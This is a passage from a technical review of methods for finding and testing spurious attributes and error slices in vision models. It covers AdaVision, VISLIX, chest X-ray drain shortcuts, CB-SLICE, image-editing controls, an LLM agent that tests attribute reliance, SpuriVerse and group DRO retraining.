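The first step needs a clear rule for which images match the description. One hypothesis in the study by Johnson and colleagues was "a photo of people feeding a giraffe". The team decided that a person had to be visible, and that either the person had to be holding food or the giraffe had to have food in its mouth. They checked such rules against the images that the participant had marked as matching. "Stop signs far away from the camera" would also need a rule, such as a limit on how much of the picture's height the sign can fill.

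The annotators in that study didn't know the model's error rate on the images or which method had produced the slice. This matters because their choices about borderline images can reintroduce the selection effect. Suppose a model is right on 80 per cent of 30 clear matches and 80 per cent of 30 borderline ones. An annotator who can see the model's answers might keep all 6 borderline errors, because they seem to fit the suspected failure, but only 4 of the 24 borderline images that the model gets right. Accuracy on the resulting 40 images is 70 per cent, and the 10-point drop comes entirely from the annotator's choices.

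In the fourth step, the comparison images should come from the same source and the same kind of search as the images that match the slice description. Web photographs may be sharper or more cluttered than the original dataset's images, and the model may do worse on all of them. If a practitioner compared snowy web photographs with the original validation set, the performance gap would reflect both the snow and the change of source.

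Small samples allow only rough conclusions. The next table gives the 95 per cent uncertainty for a measured accuracy of 60 per cent. The last column gives the uncertainty in the gap between that accuracy and an accuracy of 80 per cent on 100 comparison images.

| Matching images | Uncertainty in the accuracy | Uncertainty in the 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±25 points | ±26 points |
| 40 | ±15 points | ±17 points |
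| 100 | ±10 points | ±12 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±10 points |

With 15 matching images, a measured gap of 20 points is compatible with no gap. With 40, the true gap could be from 3 to 37 points, so a problem probably exists, but its size is unclear. Going from 100 to 200 matching images adds little precision unless the comparison set grows too.

A test on a small sample can also miss a real failure. Suppose the class accuracy is known to be 80 per cent, the true accuracy on a group is 50 per cent, and the test counts only a gap of more than 20 points as a failure. The test misses this group about 30 per cent of the time with 15 images and about 13 per cent with 40. Some of the hypotheses that Johnson and colleagues counted as wrong may therefore have been right. Someone who tests many hypotheses will also see some large gaps by chance, and needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

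### Looking for counterexamples

People who have just written a hypothesis tend to look for images that support it. Search tools can make this worse, because many retrieve the images most similar to the ones that suggested the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should instead retrieve images that contradict it.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model fails on waterbirds in bamboo. Waterbirds in bamboo that the model classifies correctly are counterexamples. If they are all large birds photographed from close up, the real problem may be small birds, and the practitioner should compare the model's accuracy on small and large birds in bamboo. Misclassified waterbirds in pine forest are evidence that the description is too narrow. If the model does just as badly in any forest, collecting more pictures of waterbirds in bamboo would fix only part of the problem.

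Noisy matching can also produce a high error rate in a group, so it helps to check whether errors become more common as images match the description more closely, as *GH-ESD* does. A person can do a simple version by hand, sorting bird images into those with no bamboo, a little bamboo and bamboo all around the bird. A steady rise in errors across these groups is better evidence than one low accuracy figure, although image quality or the size of the bird could still change along with the bamboo.

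A hypothesis that passes all these checks describes a real error slice, but testing whether the model relies on the bamboo still requires an intervention such as editing the images.

### AdaVision and VISLIX

Checking hypotheses one at a time is slow, and the result often points to a better hypothesis. AdaVision, a tool by Gao and colleagues, lets users refine a hypothesis while testing it. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching images from LAION-5B with CLIP and runs the model on them. The user marks a few results as right, wrong or off-topic. The tool then searches again, mixing the embedding of the description with those of up to three marked images, preferably errors. Simple classifiers trained on the user's marks move likely errors to the top of the list. When the user runs out of ideas, GPT-3 generates new descriptions, based partly on those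 that have already produced many errors.

Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field tried the tool on image classification, object detection and captioning. Each also used a version without the adaptive search and suggestions. They had 15 to 20 minutes per round to find descriptions with at least 8 or 10 errors, depending on the task. With the full tool, 28 people found at least one such description, compared with 16 for the simpler version, and 12 found two or more, compared with one. They also found nearly twice as many errors overall with it.

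Several of the findings look like spurious attributes. The large ImageNet classifier tended to predict "microwave" for images with a kitchen counter and "cauldron" for images with a witch's hat, even when the image contained no microwave or cauldron. Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow, but this may only mean such signs are hard to see.

The adaptive search is designed to move towards errors, so the selection effect inflates the error rate during a session even more than it inflates a slice's. To correct for this when comparing AdaVision with Domino, Gao and colleagues searched again using only the text of each description and excluded the images that users had already seen. The 28.5 per cent in the table above comes from this second search and is a fair estimate of the error rate for images of that kind on the web.

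The comparison is less fair as a contest between the two methods, because AdaVision had a person working for about 20 minutes per class and billions of images to search, while Domino had only ImageNet's validation images. The comparison also used the five AdaVision descriptions with the most errors for each class. Still, people had found those descriptions while testing the large network, and ResNet-50 made even more errors on images that matched them. Either the two networks share shortcuts because both learned from ImageNet, or the images are simply difficult.

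AdaVision is less suitable for medical or satellite images, which LAION-5B may not cover well. CLIP also handles descriptions poorly when word order matters, so a search for "a dog chasing a cat" may return images of cats chasing dogs.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for object detectors that works with the user's own validation images. The tool clusters the detector's missed objects and false detections, and uses language models to explain each error and each cluster. It shows the errors on a map. To test a new hypothesis, the user can draw around an area of the map or type a query, and the tool returns the matching errors with an estimate of the detector's performance.

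Six experts in driver-assistance systems tried VISLIX. One had noticed snow in some images and wanted to know whether it affected a car detector. The query "Car in the snow weather" returned 5 false detections and 8 missed cars. VISLIX reported a precision of 0.38 (the share of detections that were really cars) and a recall of 0.27 (the share of cars the detector found). The detector's recall on all the validation images was about 0.78, so snow looks like a serious problem.

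But these numbers imply that the slice contained only three correctly detected cars. VISLIX runs the text query only on the errors, then adds correct detections whose embeddings are close enough to those errors, whether or not they show snow. If the validation set contained another 30 correctly detected cars in snow, just outside that distance, the true recall would be 33 out of 41, or 0.80, and the snow would make no difference. The test might have given the right answer, but someone would have to find every snowy car in the validation set to know.

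The explanations need checking too. VISLIX attributed one group of errors to the detector mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but the more likely cause was that they partly hid the dogs. The experts liked the tool and found it easy to use, although two called some explanations superficial. The study didn't measure how many of the experts' hypotheses were correct. Yan and colleagues plan to extend the search beyond the validation set, which would make VISLIX more like AdaVision.

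### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

When an attribute is proposed to explain a known accuracy gap between two groups, a further check is to compare the groups when both have the attribute equally often. If the attribute causes the gap, the gap should shrink. *Slicing Through Bias* applies this idea to chest X-rays.

Chest X-ray classifiers often do better for one sex than the other, even when trained on equal numbers of men and women. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) tested whether anatomy was responsible. Cropping the breasts out of the images did not reduce the performance gaps. The gaps also varied between datasets, whereas a biological cause should produce similar gaps in all of them. The paper attributed the gaps to some unknown property of the datasets.

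*Slicing Through Bias* trained networks to recognise a collapsed lung on two public collections, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. It clustered images with and without the disease separately, using the network's own embedding, and compared the best and worst clusters. It scored each cluster by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 or 0). Because a small cluster can score badly by chance, it resampled each cluster many times and chose as the worst the one with the highest Brier score at the low end of its resampled range.

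The best and worst clusters contained different proportions of images with chest drains. (The paper reports the opposite direction to the one a drain shortcut would produce, presumably by mistake.) Among CheXpert patients without a collapsed lung, drains were also more common in men (23.0 per cent) than in women (14.7 per cent). Among those with a collapsed lung, about half of each sex had a drain.

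A short calculation shows how this could cause a gap. Suppose a model looked only for a drain and ranked every image with one above every image without one. If a share d₁ of the patients with the disease and d₀ of those without it have a drain, the model's AUC is

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(d_1-d_0)$$

This comes to 0.64 for men in CheXpert and 0.68 for women. Drains alone could therefore produce a 4-point gap in favour of women. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested collapsed-lung classifiers on the same two collections and also reports generally higher AUCs for women.

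The team then compared the AUC for men and women in CheXpert over ten random splits of the data. The difference was significant when drains appeared at their natural frequency (p < 0.001), but not when the team selected the test images so that drains were equally common in men and women (p > 0.1).

This is a better test than most hypotheses from slice discovery get, because the gap could have remained after balancing, which would have refuted the explanation. But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist, and the ten splits reused the same patients, which makes the p-values hard to interpret. Balancing the drains also partly balances anything correlated with them, such as how ill the patients are. The clusters also differed in the patients' other diseases, which the team didn't test as an explanation.

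The drain labels are another weak point. Some came from people without medical training, and the dataset excluded images on which the labellers disagreed. In ChestX-ray14, these labels show a drain in fewer than half of the patients with a collapsed lung, whereas Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80 per cent of the collapsed-lung cases in their test set.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) did not repeat the test, but their later paper, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, bears on the explanation. They trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of MedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, and found no notable difference between men and women in ChestX-ray14, so the gap may depend on the model. They also inspected five images by eye and found that three contained a drain that an automatic labeller had missed. Five images are very few,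 and the 2024 study used different labels, but the missed drains are a reason to check labels before using them to balance a test set.

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026), the second of whom also worked on the 2024 study, trained a network on CheXpert images selected so that 75 per cent of the collapsed lungs had a drain and most of the healthy ones did not. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where drains were more common in collapsed lungs, but 0.23 where they were more common in healthy ones. In the second case, it usually ranked a healthy lung with a drain above a collapsed lung without one. This shows that a network can learn the shortcut thoroughly. But the team strengthened the correlation on purpose and didn't compare men with women, so we can't infer much from the result about the size of the gap in ordinary data.

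*Slicing Through Bias* also proposes heart monitor (ECG) cables as a new spurious attribute for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The team noticed the cables while looking through the best and worst slices. They labelled 100 random images from each slice themselves, as non-experts.

| Patients | Worst slice: images with cables | Best slice: images with cables |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
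| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

The pattern is consistent with a model that treats cables as a sign of atelectasis. But the team chose these slices for their extreme scores, so the table probably exaggerates the difference that cables make. They also did not repeat the comparison of men and women with cables equally common in both groups. That the model relies on cables is therefore still a hypothesis, though a promising one. The next step would be to label cables on X-rays chosen without regard to the model's answers and compare its accuracy on images with and without them.

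## Testing whether the model relies on the attribute

Suppose the atelectasis model misses more cases when the X-ray shows no ECG cables, and this holds on X-rays chosen without regard to its predictions. That would confirm an error slice, but the model still might not use the cables. Patients on a heart monitor may be more seriously ill, or may have been X-rayed lying in bed, and the model could be responding to either difference. To show that it relies on the cables, one has to change only the cables in an image and see whether the output changes.

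Ordinary photographs have the same problem. Compared with ducks on water, ducks on land may be smaller in the picture, stand instead of swim, or belong to species that annotators mislabel more often. Any of these differences could lower a model's accuracy on ducks on land, even if the model ignored the background.

### Medium-sized birds

The Waterbirds dataset avoids much of this problem because its makers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds. If they paired birds and backgrounds at random, landbirds on water are on average the same kinds of bird as landbirds on land, so a large difference in accuracy must come from the background. One model that Konforti and colleagues tested got 99.7 per cent of landbirds right on land and 80.6 per cent on water, so the background clearly matters, although it doesn't explain the errors on its own.

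CB-SLICE traced one slice of the errors to landbirds that the model misidentified as medium-sized. About 94 per cent of medium-sized birds are waterbirds, although waterbirds make up only 23 per cent of the images, and nearly all medium-sized birds on lakes were waterbirds. Size doesn't define either class, so it is a second spurious attribute, and checking only the backgrounds would miss it.

CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models. For Waterbirds, the first part of the model predicts yes or no for each of 112 concepts that describe the bird and four that describe the background. A much simpler second part chooses the class from these predictions alone. A person can therefore change a concept from yes to no by hand and see which class the model then chooses.

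Suppose the second part starts at −2.5, adds 2.0 for a lake and 1.5 for a medium-sized bird, and outputs "waterbird" if the total is positive.

| Lake | Medium size | Total | Probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Yes | No | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| No | Yes | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| No | No | −2.5 | 0.08 |

This model correctly classifies a small landbird on a lake unless it mistakes the bird for a medium-sized one. In that case, switching off either the lake concept or the medium-size concept corrects the answer.

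CB-SLICE first looks for the concepts that matter most to the answer. For each misclassified image and each concept i, it computes

$$T_i=(1-c_i)\,D(\hat y_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+c_i\,D(\hat y_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

Here c_i is the probability the model gives to the concept, and ŷ is the model's original class probabilities. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the class probabilities with the concept switched off and on, respectively. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The method averages these scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts.

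The formula weights each switch by the probability the model gives the new value, so a concept that the model gets wrong with high confidence gets little weight. In the example, switching off "medium size" gives a divergence of 0.27. If the model gave that concept a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.3 × 0.27, or 0.08. If it gave 0.95, the score is 0.01.

CB-SLICE then clusters the misclassified images by the model's confidence in the selected concepts. It favours clusters whose images share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. To name a cluster, it switches each concept again and picks as keywords those that most change the probability that an image belongs to the cluster. Because this step measures the effect on cluster membership and not on the class prediction, a keyword can describe what the images share without being the reason for their errors. To check directly whether "medium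 size" causes the errors, one could switch it off for every image in the slice and count how many predictions become correct.

Sometimes the model gets all the keywords of a slice right but the class wrong. Konforti and colleagues interpret such slices as rare combinations of attributes. For example, their model misclassified blond men without a big nose. Blond hair without a big nose occurs in about 1.5 per cent of the men but 22 per cent of the women.

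The background may explain the size finding, because the network could have learned to predict "medium size" partly from the water. If medium-sized waterbirds appear on water as often as other waterbirds do, about nine in ten medium-sized birds in the training set are on water, compared with 26 per cent of all birds. The background would then cause the mistake about size, which would in turn lead to the wrong answer. Pasting the same bird onto a different background and checking whether the predicted size changes would test this.

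The method also needs a complete list of concepts and labels for them, because it can't identify a cue that is missing from the list. Someone with an ordinary classifier can train a bottleneck model as a stand-in, but the two models may make different mistakes. A cue found in the stand-in is a hypothesis about the deployed classifier, and testing it requires changing the images given to that classifier.

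### Changing the image

The most direct test is to remove or replace the attribute. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by cutting the source tag out of horse pictures. They also ran a different test, pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car to present the attribute without the object.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues applied this second test to ImageNet in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023). They showed that for many classes, a harmful cue alone was enough to make a classifier predict the class. Known cues include graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, a classifier is unlikely to label a picture of a bird feeder "hummingbird" by chance.

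The test is harder to interpret for a two-class classifier, which must output "waterbird" or "landbird" even for an empty lake. The useful comparison is between an empty lake and an empty forest. The test can also miss partial reliance. In the invented example, a lake on its own raises the probability of "waterbird" from 0.08 to 0.38, but the predicted class is still "landbird".

Some attributes, such as snow or evening light, are difficult to cut and paste, so researchers use image generators. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal described an early version of this approach in 2022 in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. They generated many images of a class, clustered the misclassified ones and captioned each cluster. They then generated new images from each caption to see whether the classifier failed on them more often than usual.

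*LANCE*, by Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, starts from real test images. A language model changes an image's caption, and an image editor makes the same change to the image. An advantage over generating two separate sets is that each edited image can be compared with its original.

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues found that simple ways of generating such images often change more than the user asked for, so they adapt the generator to the look of the original dataset. Even then, a generator might change a duck's pose along with the background, drawing it swimming on a lake but standing on grass.

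### A paired test with a control

A practitioner could take 100 photographs of landbirds on land and make two edited versions of each, one with the bird pasted onto a water background and a control with the bird pasted onto a different land background. The table shows how the model's answers on the edited images differ from its answers on the originals.

| New background | Right answers that become wrong | Wrong answers that become right | Change in accuracy |
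|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 12 | 2 | −10 points |
| Different land | 5 | 4 | −1 point |

If accuracy on water were the same as on the originals, a changed answer would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3 per cent of the time. The control's split of 5 to 4 is the most even possible with nine changes.

Pasting alone can cause errors by leaving rough edges or removing a shadow, and a model may do worse on any background it hasn't seen with that bird. Both problems also apply to the control, where accuracy fell by only one point, so they are unlikely to have caused the 10-point drop.

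It would still be a mistake to conclude that the model relies on water just because one split is statistically significant and the other isn't. The two edited versions need to be compared with each other. If the model got 90 of the original images right, it gets 80 right on water and 89 on the new land backgrounds. How strong the evidence is depends on which images changed:

- If the two edits changed the same answers as far as possible, 9 birds are right on the new land and wrong on water, with none the other way round. A split this uneven has a probability of about 0.4 per cent by chance.
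- If the two edits changed entirely different answers, the counts are 16 and 7, and the probability is about 9 per cent.

The practitioner should therefore keep the answer for every image, not just the totals. With 400 images in the same proportions, even the less favourable case would have a probability below 0.1 per cent.

It also helps to record the model's probabilities. If changing the background to water lowers the probability of "landbird" from 0.95 to 0.60, the prediction is still correct, but the change has affected the model.

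### When the edit itself misleads

A control can't rule out every artefact. If careless cutting leaves a thin green fringe around each bird, the fringe blends into another forest but stands out against a lake, so the model may do worse on water because of it. One check is to take landbirds that the model misclassifies on water and paste them onto land, with a second water background as the control. If the model relies on the background, it should classify many of them correctly on land, whereas a visible fringe would rarely correct its errors.

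The water backgrounds may also differ from the control in other ways. Lakes tend to be brighter and plainer than forests, so the model may be responding to brightness rather than to water. Pasting the birds onto pale sand would help separate these two explanations.

Removing an object is often riskier than adding one. To erase a chest drain from an X-ray, software has to fill the gap with synthetic lung tissue, and it may cover the faint edge of the collapsed lung. The model's output would then fall because the disease is less visible. A fair control is to erase and refill a strip of the same size near the edge of the lung but away from the drain.

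### Explanations that miss unknown cues

Editing takes work, so practitioners may prefer to look at heatmaps. Heatmaps revealed the tag in the horse pictures, but there is evidence that they are unreliable for this purpose. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to rely on planted cues, then tested three kinds of explanation methods: heatmaps, methods that measure a model's sensitivity to a concept, and methods that rank the most relevant training images.

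These explanation methods were ineffective when the user didn't already know the cue, especially if the cue had no visible location, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also highlight a cue the model didn't use. An explanation can therefore suggest an attribute to test, but a normal-looking heatmap is weak evidence that there is no shortcut.

InfEmbed, which Adebayo also worked on, partly solves this problem by tracing errors back to training images without the user having to name a cue first.

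### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

A language model can also propose attributes and test whether a vision model relies on them. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave this job to an agent, a language model that can run programs and respond to the results. Their agent uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can retrieve the images to which a vision model responds most strongly, generate new images, edit existing ones and read the vision model's scores.

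For example, the agent may suspect that a suit detector responds more strongly in offices. It runs experiments, such as changing the colour of the suit or generating suits in other places, and revises its hypothesis if the scores don't fit. When it reaches a conclusion, a second copy of Claude writes prompts for two sets of images of the object, only one of which includes the suspected attribute. If the vision model's average scores for the two sets are too close, the agent reconsiders and starts another round. Most runs took two to four rounds. In one case, the agent first concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings, then found that pictures of children playing with the bear scored highest.

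Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial models with 18 types of reliance. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. If the attribute is missing, a rule lowers the detector's score. The researchers so knew exactly what each model relied on, although a learned shortcut would usually be less clear-cut.

The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better over successive rounds. When the models relied strongly on the attribute, GPT-4 judged the agent's descriptions closer to the truth than those of three simpler methods in about 60 per cent of comparisons, a fairly small advantage over the 50 per cent that would mean no difference.

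Ten further models relied on two attributes each. Five required both together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and the agent found both in four of these cases. The other five needed only one of the two, and the agent found both in only one case, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A version that couldn't check its own conclusions never found both.

For real models, Li and colleagues report examples but no success rate. CLIP gave higher scores to teachers in classrooms and to scientists in traditional laboratories. YOLOv8, an object detector, responded more strongly to pedestrians in images with a crosswalk.

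The final check compares two sets of generated images without holding other details fixed. A picture of a scientist in a laboratory will often include a white coat, so the coat could be responsible for the higher score. Editing the room but not the person would give stronger evidence. The agent may also favour familiar associations, as it did worse on artificial models with unusual ones, such as a detector that gave aprons higher scores when men wore them. It might have similar trouble with a copyright tag on horse pictures, which is also an unusual association.

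### From single errors to tested cues

SpuriVerse, the benchmark introduced by Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, comes from the natural errors of a vision-language model. The team gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and collected its 11,225 mistakes. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. GPT-4o judged which mistakes came from a spurious correlation and named the likely cues. This left 1,717.
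2. People reviewed these cases and corrected the cues where necessary. They accepted 194.
3. The team generated ten images with each cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a cue if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate on the images with it. This left 124.

For example, a model that associates umbrellas with rain may predict rain for an image of a person holding an umbrella on a sunny day. The generated images are all sunny, and half of them include an umbrella.

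People accepted only about one in nine of the explanations GPT-4o proposed. The prompt may partly explain this, since it presented a spurious correlation as the most likely cause of the error. The low rate is still a good reason not to treat a language model's explanation of an error as a finding.

Of the 194 cues that people accepted, 64 per cent passed the image test, but the test was lenient. A model that is right on 70 per cent of images whether or not the cue is present will still show a gap of 30 points in about 11 per cent of comparisons with ten images on each side. If three such models vary independently, the chance that at least one shows this gap is about 29 per cent. Because the models saw the same images, the true chance is probably between 11 and 29 per cent. If every real cue passed the test, roughly 50 to 60 per cent of the 194 would have a real effect.

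Fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, did poorly on the finished benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played no part in selecting the cues, correctly answered 37.4 per cent of the questions about generated images with cues, compared with 78.8 per cent of questions drawn at random from the original sources. Yang and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to the cues, but the two sets contain different questions, and the second uses real photographs. Comparing the generated images with and without each cue would be a fairer test.

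Some of the 124 cases are confusions between things that look alike, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person or a scarf mistaken for a soft toy, rather than spurious attributes like a background or a watermark. About a third of all 124 involve objects that tend to appear together.

### Searching with output probabilities alone

Many commercial models return only probabilities, and their training data is secret. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for cues under these conditions. An image generator makes an image from a short description, and the classifier gives the probability of the chosen class. One language model suggests how to change the description, based on whether the probability has been rising or falling, and another rewrites it. The search runs for up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each on two high-end graphics cards, so one class can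 take about four hours.

The method also generates an image from each important word in the successful descriptions and records the classifier's score. This resembles the test that shows an attribute without the object. If the word "snow" alone produced an image that scored high for "dog sled", and the image contained no dog, the classifier might be relying on snow.

The search for spurious attributes on Waterbirds starts from "a picture of a bird". A vision-language model lists five visual details in each image that the classifier confidently assigns to the chosen class. The method then ranks the details by how often they occur. The ranked list included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

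Those are the expected answers, but the result doesn't show that the classifier relies on them. An image generator will usually put a duck on water and a sparrow on a branch, so "water" could top the list even for a classifier that used only the bird. A better test would generate the same duck with and without water and compare the classifier's probabilities. Carnemolla and colleagues check the words by using them to retrain a classifier, which shows that the words help separate the groups but doesn't test reliance directly.

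### Changing features inside the network

Researchers with access to the network can change its internal features instead of the image. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) does this without retraining the network or using attribute labels. The method cuts the images into patches and breaks down the network's response to each patch into a small number of concepts, ten per class for Waterbirds. One concept might respond to birds and another to the sea.

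The method then takes each misclassified image and nudges the network's internal numbers in the direction that would correct the answer. A waterbird that the network missed still looks like a waterbird, so if the nudge adds "sea", the network was probably missing its usual background. If a landbird was misclassified as a waterbird and the nudge removes "sea", the background probably caused the error. The score of a concept is

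$$S=\tfrac12\,(E_{\text{missed}}+E_{\text{false}})$$

where E_missed is the rise in the share of missed waterbirds on which the concept is active, and E_false is the fall in the share of landbirds misclassified as waterbirds on which it is active.

As an invented example, suppose the network misclassifies 40 waterbirds as landbirds and 30 landbirds as waterbirds. Among the waterbirds, "sea" is active on 8 before the nudge and 34 after it, a rise of 0.65. Among the landbirds, it is active on 27 before and 9 after, a fall of 0.60. The score is 0.625. A concept for beaks that went from 30 to 34 among the waterbirds and from 6 to 3 among the landbirds would score only 0.10. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55, a threshold they chose partly by looking at Waterbirds, where they already knew the spurious attribute.

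To test whether the network relied on the flagged concepts, the researchers removed them from its activations while it classified new images. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| | No change | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Waterbirds, all images | 82.1% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
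| CelebA, worst group | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

On Waterbirds, removing random concepts as a control also raised overall accuracy, so part of the gain from removing the flagged concepts was not specific to them. Only removing the flagged concepts improved accuracy on the worst group, which is good evidence that the network used them in a way that harmed that group. On CelebA, the control's result has an uncertainty of 17.9 points, so the comparison provides little evidence.

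The result does not establish what the flagged concepts represent. On Waterbirds, an automatic labeller described the top patches with words such as "bamboo" and "sea", which match the known backgrounds. On CelebA, where the known spurious attribute is gender, the patches seemed to show the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues think that gender is spread over too much of the face for one kind of patch to capture. The method also needs enough misclassified images.

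Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for spurious attributes in the connections between features. They study vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. They train a second network to imitate part of the transformer's computation using features that are easier to interpret, and they call the connections between these features a concept circuit.

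The method flags features as suspected spurious attributes of a class if they are strongly connected to the class but rarely appear with it in a broad collection of images. It returned graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, the same cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. These are two examples, and the paper gives no success rate.

Chen and colleagues classify a feature as causal if it has a strong connection and often appears with the class. This rule would wrongly count a copyright tag as causal if nearly every horse picture in the collection had one. They combine images from three datasets to reduce this risk, but it remains for any cue that the datasets share.

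In another experiment, switching off background features in a Waterbirds classifier raised its accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48 to 71 per cent, whereas switching off random features lowered it to 22 per cent. Switching off the background features also lowered accuracy on landbirds on land from 98 to 95 per cent. However, a change that only made the classifier answer "waterbird" more often would have the same two effects. The comparison doesn't include birds on water. Accuracy on landbirds on water would help distinguish the explanations, because it should rise if the classifier relied less on the background and fall if it only answered "waterbird" more often.

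This experiment also required knowing the background of the training images, so it tested a known attribute rather than discovering a new one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully capture causal relations and that a person has to interpret the features.

### How often a slice reflects reliance

None of these studies tests every slice that a method returned for model reliance and reports how many passed. They therefore give no figure for how often a slice discovery method finds a cue that the model uses. The closest results are below.

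| Cases | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: five models that need two attributes together | Agent of Li and colleagues | Found both attributes in four |
| Planted: five models that need either of two attributes | The same agent | Found both attributes in one |
| Natural: 194 cues suspected from single errors | Generated images in SpuriVerse | 124 cues passed |
| Natural: two ImageNet classes | Concept circuits | Both matched cues already known |

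The planted cases test whether a method can find reliance that the researchers know exists. They don't show how often the method's findings would be right on an ordinary model, where many of the suspected attributes may have no effect. Planted correlations in slice discovery benchmarks don't show this either. Eyuboglu and colleagues confirmed that each model was less accurate on the planted slice, but lower accuracy doesn't establish that the model's output changed with the attribute.

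For natural cases, the 64 per cent in SpuriVerse is the closest figure we have to a rate. But SpuriVerse starts from individual errors instead of slices, the figure covers only the candidates left after people had rejected most of them, and the test is lenient. Most other natural cases, such as the horse tag and CLIP's preference for colour in pictures of expensive televisions, are single demonstrations that researchers chose to publish.

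Johnson and colleagues counted 73 per cent of Domino hypotheses as correct. If a hypothesis also had to pass a reliance test, the share passing both in their study could not be higher than 73 per cent, and it could be much lower.

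## Retraining after a slice is found

After confirming a slice on new images, a practitioner can collect more images of it, correct its labels, or retrain the model using the discovered groups as group labels. The best choice depends on why the model fails on the slice.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the slice is a rare subgroup, the most direct remedy is to collect more images of it, because giving extra weight to a few images can't make them more varied. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds with group DRO and a strong penalty on large parameter values, its accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group.

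Chen and colleagues collected 500 extra images from the slices where their bear classifier was least accurate, and overall accuracy rose from 78.0 to 83.9 per cent. But 500 random images raised it to 81.7 per cent, so nearly two-thirds of the gain came from having more data. Choosing images by slice mattered much more for an object detector, whose average precision rose by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for random images.

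If a spurious correlation causes the slice's errors, the new images have to be exceptions to it. More images from the same source would mostly repeat the correlation. The Waterbirds training set would need 1,001 more images of waterbirds on land to match the number on water, and finding them at the current proportions would mean going through about 86,000 images. Searching the web for ducks in forests is faster, but if all the exceptions come from one website, its watermark or image quality could become a new spurious attribute.

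Wrong labels need correcting. Retraining for the worst group could do harm here, because a mislabelled group has a high loss, so it gets more weight, which pushes the network to fit the wrong labels. Keywords can help find such images. In ImageNet, Kim and colleagues used the keyword "boar" to find pictures of wild boar labelled "pig", and "desk" to find pictures labelled "computer mouse" that also showed a desktop computer. No single label is right for the desk pictures, so it may be better to accept either answer. It makes sense to correct the held-out labels before retraining, since the slice may then disappear.

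### Retraining for the worst group

Group labels suit spurious correlations best, because the training set usually contains some exceptions to the correlation and ordinary training gives them little weight. The first step is to assign every training image to a group.

For B2T, Kim and colleagues use CLIP to compare each training image with phrases built from the discovered keywords, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest". They label the image's background as land or water according to the phrase that fits best. Together with the class label, this gives four groups. GEORGE uses its clusters as the groups. For UNBOX, Carnemolla and colleagues adapt the B2T procedure and count an image as an exception if it fits the words found for the opposite class better than those for its own.

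The second step is to train with group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, n_g is the number of training images in group g, and ℓ is the loss on image x_i with label y_i.

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group. After computing the loss ℓ on an image from group g, it multiplies q_g by e^{ηℓ}, where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then updates the network as usual, but scales the update by q_g. Suppose all four weights start at 25 per cent and the losses are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.5 for landbirds on water, 1.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. After one update for each group with an exaggerated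 step size of 1, waterbirds on land have 46 per cent of the weight and landbirds on land have 15 per cent. The algorithm takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training.

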